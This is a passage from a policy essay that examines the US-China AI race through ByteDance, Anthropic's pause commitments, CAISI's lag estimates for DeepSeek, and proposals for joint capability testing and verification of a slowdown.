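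Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do, and delay its own models if necessary. To apply this to ByteDance, Anthropic would need to know about ByteDance's security and internal safeguards, which it can't learn from a capability test through BytePlus.

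These rules may soon have practical consequences. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought AI itself explained much of the increase. This doesn't meet the threshold, which concerns AI capabilities overall and requires a comparison with progress over at least three generations of models. Anthropic can also act without these rules. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and Amodei presented the six-week delay as voluntary.

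### How officials use CAISI's results

The US government has used CAISI's tests to promote American AI. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, the Secretary of Commerce announced that American AI "dominates". The best American model had a clear advantage in the tests, but calling that dominance is a political judgment. CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, all of them open-weight, so its results couldn't show how American AI compared with Chinese AI in general.

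Critics reply that an evaluator inside the Department of Commerce has an interest in results that favour American companies. That is a fair reason to want other institutes to repeat its tests. But readers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a few months from CAISI's estimates of the lag, because it isn't clear which result the government would prefer. A long lag helps to sell American models abroad and makes export controls look effective, but a short one supports Trump's view that the country must not slow down and could help CAISI ask for a larger budget.

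People can use CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind for all of these purposes. Opponents of a slowdown can stress how short eight months is, and people selling American software can stress that DeepSeek is behind. If evaluators missed a more capable closed Chinese model, the estimate would overstate China's overall lag, but the comparison with DeepSeek wouldn't change.

Companies in the debate have similar interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports controls on their access to chips. It also needs investors to believe that it leads, and regulators to believe that its rivals are close enough to make it risky for Anthropic to pause alone. Its estimate of the lag therefore deserves the same scrutiny as CAISI's.

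### Shared testing and the talks with China

Uncertainty about the other side's models can also be a reason to test them together. Amodei comes close to this argument when he calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down and asks governments to take verification seriously in talks with authoritarian states. Anthropic also recommends in its policy that countries harmonise their AI rules, including the evidence they require from developers.

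This argument is strong if the best Chinese model is closer than evaluators thought, because joint tests would catch that kind of mistake. If closed Chinese models are weaker than open ones, testing them is less useful, because foreign evaluators have already measured the best released models. Those evaluators would still know little about models that companies keep for internal use.

Capability tests can't verify a slowdown on their own. A company that had promised to slow down could submit its current model for testing while it trained a much stronger one in secret. To detect this, inspectors would have to see how the company uses its chips, or work inside it as METR's staff have done at Anthropic. Joint benchmarks could at least produce an agreed account of how good each country's released models are. A secure enclave would let ByteDance take part without handing over its weights.

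Both governments would also have to want to know the results. A country that is behind may not want the tests to confirm it, and a Chinese company that has nearly caught up may fear that a good result would bring tighter export controls. Joint tests could even make a slowdown less likely. If they showed that China was only two months behind, Trump would have a stronger argument for refusing one.

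After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It isn't clear whether the two governments' talks have covered testing. A hotline lets one government warn the other after an incident, but it doesn't require either to let the other examine its models.

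China may find Amodei's combination of safety talks and chip controls hard to accept. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. American supporters of both policies think the controls make a slowdown safe. But if Chinese officials see the slowdown as another way to hold China back, they have little reason to let American evaluators into ByteDance.

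### Does talk of a race do harm?

Some critics object to the idea of a race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author wrote with researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the race story has benefited technology companies. It cites a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale AI in 2022 and contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. It also attributes the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, would dominate permanently.

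Companies can profit from a true claim, so the contracts don't rule out a race. The more serious worry is that claiming there is a race could start one. Suppose each government would prefer to slow down, but only if it expected the other to do the same. If each becomes convinced that the other is racing, both will keep going. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the same zero-sum thinking, in which whoever builds AGI first wins.

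An estimate that puts China three months closer would make the story of an AI race more persuasive, but it wouldn't show that China is racing. That depends on what Chinese leaders and companies are trying to do. Astral Codex Ten argues that they don't really believe in superintelligence and plan to follow a year or two behind while they put AI into factories, robots and weapons. Brookings also describes national programmes to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government. But ByteDance's founder reportedly wants its Seed team to aim for the highest possible intelligence. Even if evaluators could measure the capabilities of Seed's models perfectly, they still wouldn't know which of these goals will prevail.

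In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why model capabilities should count for more than manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

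ByteDance's position in an AI race depends on what the race is for. Its flagship model trails the best American and Chinese ones, so ByteDance is probably not China's strongest competitor in a race to build the most capable model. But its chatbot, Doubao, became the most popular in China, so ByteDance may be one of the most important companies to watch in a race to get AI into everyday use. A lag measured in months on coding and science tests is little help in judging its position in that second race.
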